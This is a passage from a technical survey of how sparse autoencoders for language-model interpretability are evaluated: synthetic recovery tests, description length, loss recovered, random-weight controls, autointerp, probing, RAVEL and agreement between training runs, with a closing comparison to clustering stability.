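Correlation and a wrong L0 cause the failures in the toy models above, but SAEs can also fail without either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 independent features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once. They gave every SAE the correct width and L0, and counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the nearest latent's. In a random dictionary of this size, the nearest latent would typically have a similarity of only about 0.35.

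| SAE design | Features recovered, equal firing rates | Features recovered, unequal firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal firing rates, the three failing designs had an explained variance of about 0.67, which many researchers would consider respectable. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features in each activation, which allows fewer alternative solutions. The result is still surprising, because the number of active features varied between activations, and BatchTopK can adapt to that variation while TopK cannot.

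The failures are not due to the data having several exact solutions. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1, so Hillar and Sommer's condition holds for activations with up to 50 active features, and these data almost never have more. TopK's success also shows that the activations contain enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues call the failures expected, because dictionary learning is computationally hard and is not identifiable under weak conditions. Computational difficulty is the more plausible reason here. At an explained variance of 0.67, the SAEs were also too far from an exact solution for the uniqueness theorem to apply to them.

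The simple encoder probably also contributes. Suppose an SAE has all the true directions and estimates each feature's value by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction. Interference from the 20 active features gives each absent feature a random estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Among nearly 3,200 absent features, more than 50 would have estimates above 1, the typical value of a feature that is present. With such an encoder, even the true dictionary reconstructs activations poorly, so a wrong dictionary can more easily do better.

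In the version with unequal firing rates, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, although TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, which is understandable because the most common 8% accounted for about 55% of all occurrences and the most common 43% for about 99%. A dictionary can therefore miss more than half of the features and lose very little variance.

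This test is simpler than a language model because its features are independent. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. That is likely, but TopK's result was nearly perfect, so we can't assume that one design's failure will carry over to another.

### Description length

*Interpretability as Compression* illustrates the code length introduced earlier, L0 × (B + log₂ W) bits, with a GPT-2 SAE that has 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value.

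| Way of describing one activation | Bits |
|---|---|
| SAE | 1,405 |
| The 768 raw coordinates | 5,376 |
| A separate latent for every possible input | 13,993 |

The SAE's code is the shortest, but the comparison favors it because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing. The paper also compares SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, all with equal reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAE had latents that resembled whole digits, and the densest had latents for small spots. Choosing the shortest code avoids both extremes and selects an SAE whose latents resemble pen strokes, which looks like the sensible answer.

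It is less dependable at choosing between plausible dictionaries. When latents are either on or off, the paper measures code length as the sum of H(p) over the latents, where p is the probability that a latent fires and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The formula applies to f₁ and f₂. The compound dictionary has a separate latent for each combination of the two that occurs, and both dictionaries reconstruct everything.

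| f₁ alone | Both | f₂ alone | L0, true | L0, compound | Bits, true | Bits, compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.94 | 2.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.87 | 1.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.85 | 1.76 |

The compound dictionary has the lower L0 every time. Description length is shorter for the true dictionary in the top row, but not in the middle row, where the features are strongly correlated. *Interpretability as Compression* treats splitting as the preferred outcome in such cases, because the combination is common enough to justify its own latent. Splitting is reasonable if the aim is a short explanation, but it does not recover the features that generated the data.

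The bottom row shows absorption. For a parent and child of this kind, the formula favors absorption whenever the parent feature is active on less than half of the inputs, and sometimes, as here, when it is more common. The paper suggests a hierarchical code that uses bits to encode the child only when the parent is active. Under this code, the true dictionary needs 1.57 bits, fewer than the absorbed one. But the absorbed dictionary would also need 1.57 bits under a code that used the fact that its latents never fire together, so the ranking depends on which regularities the code may use.

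Description length is also hard to use for choosing L0 at a fixed width. *Sparse but Wrong* objects that the method compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, whereas changing L0 at a fixed width changes that error. The method therefore cannot select L0 unless someone also decides how many bits a given amount of error should count as.

Later work uses description length to choose the kind of unit a dictionary should contain. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on together. Larger blocks always score better on reconstruction alone. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, blocks also gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the concepts found in those activations typically had two to four dimensions.

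On synthetic data made from curves and surfaces, the best-matching block recovered 93–97% of the variance of each true component, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This supports using blocks when features have several dimensions. It does not directly validate description length, because the synthetic test measured recovery and the description-length comparison used real activations.

### Loss recovered

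Squared error treats all directions in an activation alike, even if the model ignores some of them. Researchers therefore also replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. A common version of the score is

(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L_model)

where L_model is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero. A score of 1 means that the SAE did no harm.

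An SAE can score close to 1 on this scale and still cause a meaningful increase in loss. If the normal loss is 3.0 and setting the activation to zero raises it to 12.0, an SAE that raises it to 3.2 scores 0.98. That increase of 0.2 can be as large as the difference in loss between two language models of quite different sizes.

Unlike squared error, loss recovered shows whether the reconstruction keeps what the model needs for its predictions. But it depends only on the reconstruction, so two dictionaries with identical reconstructions get the same score even if only one has absorbed a feature. In the two-feature example with one active latent, the wrong dictionary would probably score higher if later layers use both features, because the true dictionary often drops one of them. Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE held near random directions scored about as well on this kind of test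 as an ordinary ReLU SAE.

A whitening experiment suggests that loss recovered can also fail to match the usefulness of individual latents. Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening. The TopK results are the cleaner comparison because both versions had the same L0.

| TopK SAEs | Ordinary | Whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.990 | 0.968 |
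| Explained variance | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Probing accuracy with one latent | 0.754 | 0.809 |

Both reconstruction scores fell while probing accuracy rose, and ReLU SAEs had the same pattern. Someone who selected SAEs by reconstruction would therefore have rejected the ones that were better at isolating labelled concepts. The experiment does not establish that the whitened dictionaries were closer to the ground truth, because probing accuracy is also an unvalidated proxy.

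### Comparing at a fixed width and L0

Holding width and L0 fixed removes the bias towards larger dictionaries, but it does not make the comparison valid. The two dictionaries in the worked example had the same width and L0, and the wrong one still scored better. The wrong SAE also scored better in the 50-feature model at an L0 of 5. If the shared L0 is too low, the comparison favours the SAE that mixes features most effectively.

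Fixing width and L0 at their correct values helps more, but Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with unequal firing rates had the correct width and L0, and explained variance still could not distinguish them. Explained variance did better with the same four designs on the synthetic benchmark SynthSAEBench. At an L0 of 20, it ranked them in exactly the order of their similarity to the true features, with TopK first and Matryoshka last. At an L0 of 100, only BatchTopK and JumpReLU were reversed, by tiny margins. Reconstruction at a fixed size can therefore be informative, but it was informative on only one of these two synthetic data sets, and a researcher with a language model does not know which one the model resembles.

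An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning consistent features across training runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that on GPT-2 small, at an L0 of about 32, an SAE with a matching-pursuit encoder had an explained variance of 0.98, against 0.87 for a ReLU SAE. But two training runs of the matching-pursuit SAE had an MCC of only 0.64 with each other, compared with 0.86 for the ReLU SAE. If a single true dictionary of that width exists, at least one of the matching-pursuit runs must have been well short of it, because two dictionaries very close to the true one would also be close to each other. Duplicates explain part of the low MCC, since about a sixth of the matching-pursuit SAE's latents were unusable and most of those were copies.

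### What reconstruction does measure well

Explained variance is very reliable and good at detecting whether training has improved a dictionary at all. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with controls that had some weights fixed at or held near random values, using three training runs for each. They made 30 comparisons per score across three model layers.

| Score | Comparisons in which the trained SAE was significantly better |
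|---|---|
| Explained variance | 30 of 30 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 21 of 30 |
| Causal editing | 20 of 30 |

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, explained variance was 0.852 for BatchTopK SAEs and 0.785 for those held near random directions. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.001 for both. The other two scores varied much more between runs, which made real differences harder to detect.

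Reconstruction also measures how much of an activation a dictionary leaves out. If explained variance is 0.71, the other 29% of the variance is in the reconstruction error, and no description of the latents can account for it. This matters to anyone who wants to replace an activation with its reconstruction or claim that a set of latents fully describes a layer. Loss recovered measures this kind of omission by its effect on the model's predictions. A low value of either metric is good evidence that a dictionary is incomplete or that its encoder is poor, but a high value is compatible with latents that mix, split or absorb the true features.

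## Interpretability, probing and editing scores compared with random controls

Explained variance can be high even when latents mix or absorb features, so researchers also score the latents themselves. Three common scores are autointerp, sparse probing and RAVEL. RAVEL, a causal editing score, measures whether swapping latent values changes one of the model's answers without changing the others.

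### How the three scores work

In the original autointerp method, from OpenAI, a language model read a description of a neuron and simulated how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a later method from the research group EleutherAI cut the cost about 150-fold, partly by asking only whether a latent fires. SAEBench uses a similar method, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out in detail:

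1. Collect 15 passages in which the latent fires, 10 with the strongest activations and 5 sampled in proportion to strength, and highlight the tokens that activate it.
2. Ask a language model to describe the latent from these passages.
3. Take 14 new passages without highlighting: 2 with very strong activations, 2 sampled in proportion to strength, and 10 random ones.
4. Ask a language model to list the passages in which the latent should fire, given the description. The score is the share of the 14 that it classifies correctly.

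Sparse probing uses labelled texts, such as biographies labelled by profession. For each concept, the researcher averages every latent's value over each text and picks the latent whose average differs most between texts with and without the concept. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label from that latent alone, or from the best five, and the score is its accuracy on new texts. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, each with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts.

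RAVEL uses facts about cities and Nobel laureates. To make a model place Paris in Japan, the researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the edited values back into an activation, and the model continues from there. The cause score is how often the targeted attribute changes, and the isolation score is how often other attributes, such as the language of Paris, stay the same. The RAVEL score is the average of the two. Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 examples and test it on 3,000. For comparison, a supervised method that learns its own directions for the edit scored 0.87.

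None of these scores has a natural zero. For example, an edit that does nothing has a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1, which average to about 0.5.

| Score | Outside information | Score with uninformative latents |
|---|---|---|
| Autointerp in SAEBench | a language model's judgement | about 0.71, by always answering "none" |
| Autointerp with equal numbers of activating and random passages | a language model's judgement | 0.5 |
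| Sparse probing | concept labels | 0.5 |
| RAVEL | known attributes | about 0.5 |

Only autointerp works without labels. Sparse probing requires them to choose latents and to train and test the classifier, and RAVEL requires them to train and test the mask. These two scores are therefore only partly unsupervised, because the dictionary is trained without labels but scored on concepts that someone chose in advance. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such scores cover only a fraction of an SAE's latents.

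### The logic of a random control

Nobody can check these scores against the true features of a language model, but a random control offers a partial check. The researcher builds a second system that lacks whatever the score should detect, such as learned features, and scores it the same way. If the control scores as high as the real system, a high score is not evidence of learned features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title alludes to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon, turns this into a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the result could have come from random computation, and its p-value is

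(1 + number of control runs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of control runs).

With three control runs, the p-value from ranking the real score among the control scores can't fall below 0.25, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 runs. Researchers with fewer runs have to make assumptions about how the scores vary.

A tie with the control does not show that the real system learned nothing, because the score may be too crude to detect what it learned. Beating the control is not enough to validate a score either. Explained variance reliably separates trained SAEs from partly random ones, but it can rank a wrong dictionary above the true one. The conclusion also depends on what the researcher randomised. Of the two main studies of SAE scores, one randomised the language model and the other randomised parts of the SAE.

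### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model. The first version was the model before any training. In the second, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In the third, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. A separate control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so no token had a consistent vector.

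The researchers scored 100 latents per SAE, mostly with a variant of autointerp called fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores, while the control with inconsistent embeddings scored near chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. The autointerp gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that autointerp separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

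The random models had no learned concepts, but they still carried information about which token they were processing. Some latents fired on particular words, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Stark", which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues use a simple model to show why such latents might appear even with random weights. If an input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse values z, so an SAE can still find sparse structure that came from the text. They also find some evidence that random networks make their inputs sparser, but do not determine which effect dominates.

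Heap and colleagues did find one measure that distinguished trained models from random ones, the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. This entropy is low if the latent fires on one word and high if it fires on many. On average, it rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. The latents in random models that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions, and only trained models had latents of this kind with good descriptions.

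The single-token latents did have predictable firing patterns, so autointerp scored them correctly. They may even be the correct features of a random network, a possibility Heap and colleagues accept. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their result shows that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation. It also suggests a problem with ranking two SAEs on the same trained model, since a dictionary full of single-token latents could outscore one with abstract latents that are harder to describe.

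A smaller experiment in the paper is more directly relevant to whether autointerp scores can rank SAEs. It compared a small SAE with the standard one on the 1-billion-parameter model. The small SAE had twice as many latents as dimensions, with four active per token. The standard SAE was 32 times as wide, with 32 active per token. The small SAE had clearly worse reconstruction, but the two had similar autointerp scores.

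According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks thought the results were valid but partly due to the automated interpretability pipeline. This is a second-hand report, but the usual pipeline has weaknesses that make high scores easier to get.

### What autointerp leaves untested

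The descriptions often rely on a latent's strongest activations, which may not be typical. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) instead used a test in which a judge picks out the one passage that does not activate a latent from several that do. Accuracy was up to 20% higher with passages from the top tenth of activations than with passages from the bottom tenth. Accuracy on the weakest activations was still above chance, so they carried some meaning. People averaged 65% over 56 latents and scored above 80% on a third of them.

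Some newer work samples more evenly. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated interpretation, takes five passages from each of four bands of activation strength. It still draws non-activating passages at random, which leaves a more serious problem.

Random passages make overly broad descriptions look accurate. Suppose a latent fires only on labradors, but its description is "dogs". In the SAEBench test, if none of the 10 random passages mentions a dog, this description classifies all 14 passages correctly and scores 1. If the 10 passages were all about other breeds, it would classify only the 4 labrador passages correctly and score 0.29.

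Random passages also hide absorption. Suppose a *dog* latent fires on every breed except labradors, and its description is again "dogs". If one passage in 1,000 mentions a labrador, the 10 random passages will include such a passage only about 1% of the time, so the latent will almost always score as if it had no gap.

Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that the language model's judgements correlate with human ones. This is a reason to trust the model's judgements, but a human given the same passages would miss the same errors.

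### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The researchers compared them with three frozen baselines:

- *Frozen decoder*: the dictionary's directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
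- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The encoder learns freely.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights stay random, which largely fixes what each latent responds to. The thresholds for firing and the decoder still learn.

The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160.

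| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

For JumpReLU SAEs, the explained variances in the same order were 0.85, 0.79, 0.58 and 0.60. In a single autointerp run, where guessing would score 0.5, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. In single runs at L0s of 160 and above, the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 on RAVEL, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for the frozen decoder.

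The paper's abstract reports that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline came that close on all three. The frozen decoder was far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder was behind on probing by 0.06 with one latent and 0.13 with five.

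Relative differences in accuracy can also make the gaps look smaller than they are. Korznikov and colleagues report that, with five latents, the best frozen baseline scored 3.0% to 7.9% lower than the fully trained SAE. The largest gap was on layer 19 of Gemma, where the baseline's accuracy was 0.829 and the trained SAE's was 0.900. The baseline therefore misclassified 17.1% of texts and the trained SAE 10.0%, which means the baseline made about 70% more mistakes.

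RAVEL scores have a floor of about 0.5. On layer 12, the fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that floor and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. At the other two sites, nearly all the scores, including those of the trained SAEs, lie between 0.48 and 0.53. Shi and colleagues conclude that layer 12 is the only informative site for this test. On Llama, for example, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.485 on RAVEL even though it had evidently collapsed, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527, so similar RAVEL scores at this site are very weak evidence of what either SAE learned.

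The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for autointerp and probing, because both scores use only the latents' values, which the encoder computes. The decoder affects them only indirectly, by shaping what the encoder learns. A soft-frozen SAE with an autointerp score of 0.88 may therefore have learned sensible firing patterns, even though its decoder directions are partly random. Autointerp scores fell sharply when the firing patterns were mostly random.

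### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

A direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still turn by 37 degrees. If w is the starting direction and f is a feature direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, the SAE can move the latent to

0.8w + 0.6f,

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. By chance, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Even the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. The permitted learned component is therefore about 29 times the typical chance overlap.

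Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent. They infer that the soft-frozen baseline must work by combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments". But the calculation only rules out reaching a feature's direction exactly, not reaching a similarity of 0.6, which is a large learned component. Elsewhere in the paper, they call their account of the mechanism a hypothesis.

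The researchers also tested stricter limits, which allow a more direct check. The last row below uses a frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, as in the soft-frozen rows. (The frozen decoder in the earlier table started from random directions that followed the covariance of the activations, which improved its reconstruction.)

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest component along a new direction | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
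|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and RAVEL scores change as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But even at 0.95 the learned component can be as large as 0.31, around 15 times the typical chance overlap. RAVEL and explained variance both drop most when the learned component is removed entirely, with RAVEL falling from 0.681 to 0.562. This suggests that even modest learned components contribute substantially to both measures. Probing does not drop at that point, which makes sense because it never uses the decoder directly.

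Small learned components could be enough for RAVEL because its mask can select many latents. Suppose ten latents each have a component of 0.6 along the same feature, and their random parts are unrelated. If we add the ten directions, the learned parts accumulate and the random parts partly cancel, so the sum has a cosine of 0.92 with the feature. Nobody has shown that soft-frozen SAEs do this, but it would explain how they can match fully trained ones.

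The soft-frozen result still shows that neither RAVEL nor autointerp can be trusted to rank dictionaries by how accurate their directions are. Even a latent that by luck started at a similarity of 0.09 with some feature could reach only about 0.67 after moving as far as the limit allows. The dictionary's directions must therefore be far from almost any list of true features, and its MCC would be low. On layer 12, this did not lower the RAVEL score at all and barely lowered the autointerp score.

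Korznikov and colleagues chose the 0.8 limit partly because ordinary SAEs seemed to learn little about directions early in training. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training and 0.86 by the end, but at the 5% point most directions were still close to their random starting points. They call this *lazy training*. But *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that directions can keep changing long after reconstruction has levelled off. On a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction settled by epoch 20, when the directions from different runs agreed no better than random dictionaries. Their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 2.4 times the random level, so an early plateau in reconstruction is a poor guide to how much the finished SAE has learned.

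### Tens of thousands of latents to choose from

Sparse probing picks the best latent for each concept, and a wide dictionary has many to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size alone can inflate the score, because some latents will correlate with a concept by chance.

The frozen encoder probably reaches an accuracy of 0.64 because a few random directions happen to overlap slightly with the language model's learned representation of the concept. Luck with the 4,000 training texts alone can't explain the result, because accuracy is measured on separate test texts, where a latent unrelated to the concept would score about 0.5.

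A simplified calculation indicates how much the number of latents could matter. Suppose the activations for texts with and without a concept form two round clouds whose centres are 8 standard deviations apart. A classifier that uses a direction with cosine similarity c to the line between the centres separates the clouds by 8c standard deviations.

| Random directions to choose from | Typical best similarity | Accuracy |
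|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 53% |
| 2,304 | 0.07 | 61% |
| 73,728 | 0.09 | 64% |

Having a few thousand candidates helps considerably, but having 32 times as many adds only about three points. Real activations are not spherically distributed, so the exact figures mean little, but the available measurements fit the general pattern. Karvonen and colleagues found that probing the 2,304 raw coordinates of Gemma's layer-12 activations gave an accuracy of 0.65, and the frozen encoder did no better with 73,728 latents.

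The raw coordinates are also a useful baseline for trained SAEs. If their 0.65 is the accuracy available without any dictionary, the fully trained SAE's 0.72 is an improvement of 0.07, not 0.22. A difference of 0.02 between two SAE designs is therefore a sizeable part of the total improvement, and distinguishing it from noise takes several runs.

### Controls on a more demanding test

Shi and colleagues accept that high scores can arise with little change in the dictionary's directions, but they add that the frozen baselines still learn in other ways. They also point to a test on which a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs. The test uses a process in GPT-2 small that researchers largely understand, how the model decides which of two people a sentence should name next. It checks whether only a few latent edits have the same effect as replacing the activation with one from a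 sentence with different names. The limit on edits makes it harder to assemble a good direction from many poor ones, which may be why the random directions did worse.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines on the same data, score them in the same way, and report the gap on each score separately. These gaps are more informative than raw scores for ranking designs, provided that the control randomises the part of the SAE that the score depends on. An autointerp score therefore needs to be compared with the frozen-encoder baseline. Testing a claim about directions requires the frozen-decoder baseline and a score that uses those directions.

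## Agreement between training runs as a measure of quality

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If two SAEs with different seeds learn the same latents from the same activations, those latents are unlikely to be accidents of the starting point. Measuring this agreement requires no labels or list of true features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* treats such agreement as a prerequisite for recovering the true features.

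A common measure is the pairwise MCC, which is the MCC with a second learned dictionary in place of the true one. It is 1 if both runs learned the same directions, up to order and sign.

Suppose every latent in both runs has a cosine similarity of g with its true feature (its recovery). If the two runs' errors are unrelated, matched latents have a similarity of about g² with each other (their agreement). A recovery of 0.90 then gives an agreement of about 0.81, so agreement underestimates recovery. But if both runs make the same errors, their agreement is 1 whatever g is. High agreement is therefore evidence of recovery only if inaccurate dictionaries tend to have different errors.

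### How far SAEs agree on language models

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched the latents one to one by encoder weights and again by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M.

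With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so some latents must reappear far more reliably than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found the same split among 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. About 52% of latents had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% had one in at most 5%.

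Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They want researchers to report agreement routinely, because otherwise nobody can replicate a finding about a latent or reuse its description with another SAE. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, had a pairwise MCC of about 0.80, while unrelated random dictionaries of that size would score below 0.2. The 0.80 is compatible with the 42% because it is an average similarity rather than a count of close matches, and because these SAEs were half as wide and used a different part of the model. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest pairwise MCC, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one.

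Agreement was much higher for common latents. The rarest, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common. Latents with similar directions also had similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, the closest pairs averaged 8.3 and the most distant averaged 1.7.

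Agreement also depends on the number of active latents. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for SAEs of equal width on GPT-2.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Latents that reappear in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% |
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% |

For TopK, agreement falls as explained variance rises. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement at higher *k* and in wider dictionaries. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of latents on Pythia-70m reappeared in both other runs at *k* = 64, but only 3% did at *k* = 256, partly because most latents had almost stopped firing. Agreement is therefore biased towards small dictionaries and a low L0, the opposite of reconstruction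 error. Someone who used agreement to choose *k* on GPT-2 would pick the lowest value tested, even though a low L0 can force latents to mix features.

Agreement does not rank SAE designs consistently either. ReLU SAEs agreed more across training runs than TopK SAEs in the experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues and by Paulo and Belrose, but less in those by Song and colleagues.

### Tests with known features

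Song and colleagues also used synthetic data to compare the pairwise MCC of TopK SAEs with their MCC against the true features.

| True features | Latents | MCC with the true features | Pairwise MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When the width was right, the two measures also rose together during training. Song and colleagues conclude that pairwise MCC is a justifiable proxy for recovery and, in practice, a lower bound on it.

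In the middle row, the SAE has twice as many latents as there are features, and Song and colleagues attribute the gap to runs choosing different but equally good latents for the same feature. Part of the gap probably also arises because the MCC with the true features covers only the 80 latents that match best, while the pairwise MCC covers all 160, including any that match nothing.

The test with 16 features is less demanding than it looks. It compared the TopK SAE with a ReLU SAE, which had an MCC of 0.63 with the true features. Because the data had only eight dimensions, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would already have an MCC of about 0.6, by a rough calculation. Agreement therefore distinguished an almost perfect dictionary from one close to chance, which is easier than ranking two partly correct dictionaries.

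Song and colleagues support the link with an identifiability theorem like Hillar and Sommer's. Any two SAEs that meet its conditions (exact reconstruction, independent directions and varied enough data) must have the same dictionary. Agreement implies that the SAEs have recovered the true dictionary only if that dictionary also meets the conditions, with the same width and at most *k* active features. The theorem does not apply to SAEs on language models, because their reconstructions are not exact.

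### Stability in clustering

Statisticians have long used agreement to choose the number of clusters. They cluster several random samples of the data and prefer the number for which the results vary least. The idea is that an algorithm set to find too many clusters must split a real one, and the one it splits will vary from sample to sample.

In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál studied algorithms that always find the best value of an objective, such as the squared error in k-means. They proved that the stability of these algorithms on large samples depends on whether a single clustering is best for the whole population. If one is, the results from large samples all approach it, and therefore approach one another. If instead the data have a mirror symmetry that turns each best clustering into a different one, a sample and its mirror image are equally likely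 but lead to different clusterings, so the results remain unstable however large the samples are.

One of their examples has two clear clusters, with half the points spread evenly from 0 to 4 and half from 12 to 16. K-means with three clusters must split one of these intervals, and the squared error is 0.83 whichever it splits. The interval it splits therefore varies between samples, which correctly suggests that three is the wrong number.

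If the left interval instead has 49% of the data and the right one 51%, splitting the right interval gives an error of 0.82 and splitting the left gives 0.84. With enough data, ideal k-means always splits the right interval, so three clusters are perfectly stable even though there are still only two real clusters. Real data are rarely symmetric, so Ben-David and colleagues concluded that stability is not a suitable way to choose the number of clusters.

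von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, later called this conclusion largely an artefact of assuming ideal algorithms. Real k-means starts from random centres and can get stuck. If two centres start in the left interval, they will probably stay there, so different runs can still disagree. She argued that stability can often detect too many clusters but not reliably too few, although the proof for real k-means covers only two well-separated groups on a line. She expected the method to work for around ten clusters, not a hundred. Mourer (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, tries to detect too few clusters by also requiring that no cluster can itself be divided in a stable way.

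SAE training can get stuck in local optima too, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they found to the many local optima of the loss. Better training might therefore increase agreement, but the runs could still agree on a wrong dictionary. In the earlier example with two true features and one latent allowed per activation, f₁ occurred alone more often than f₂. A single dictionary had the lowest error, and it consisted of f₁ and a direction between f₁ and f₂. Ideal training runs would all reach this dictionary, so their pairwise MCC would be 1, but its MCC with the true features is only 0.88.

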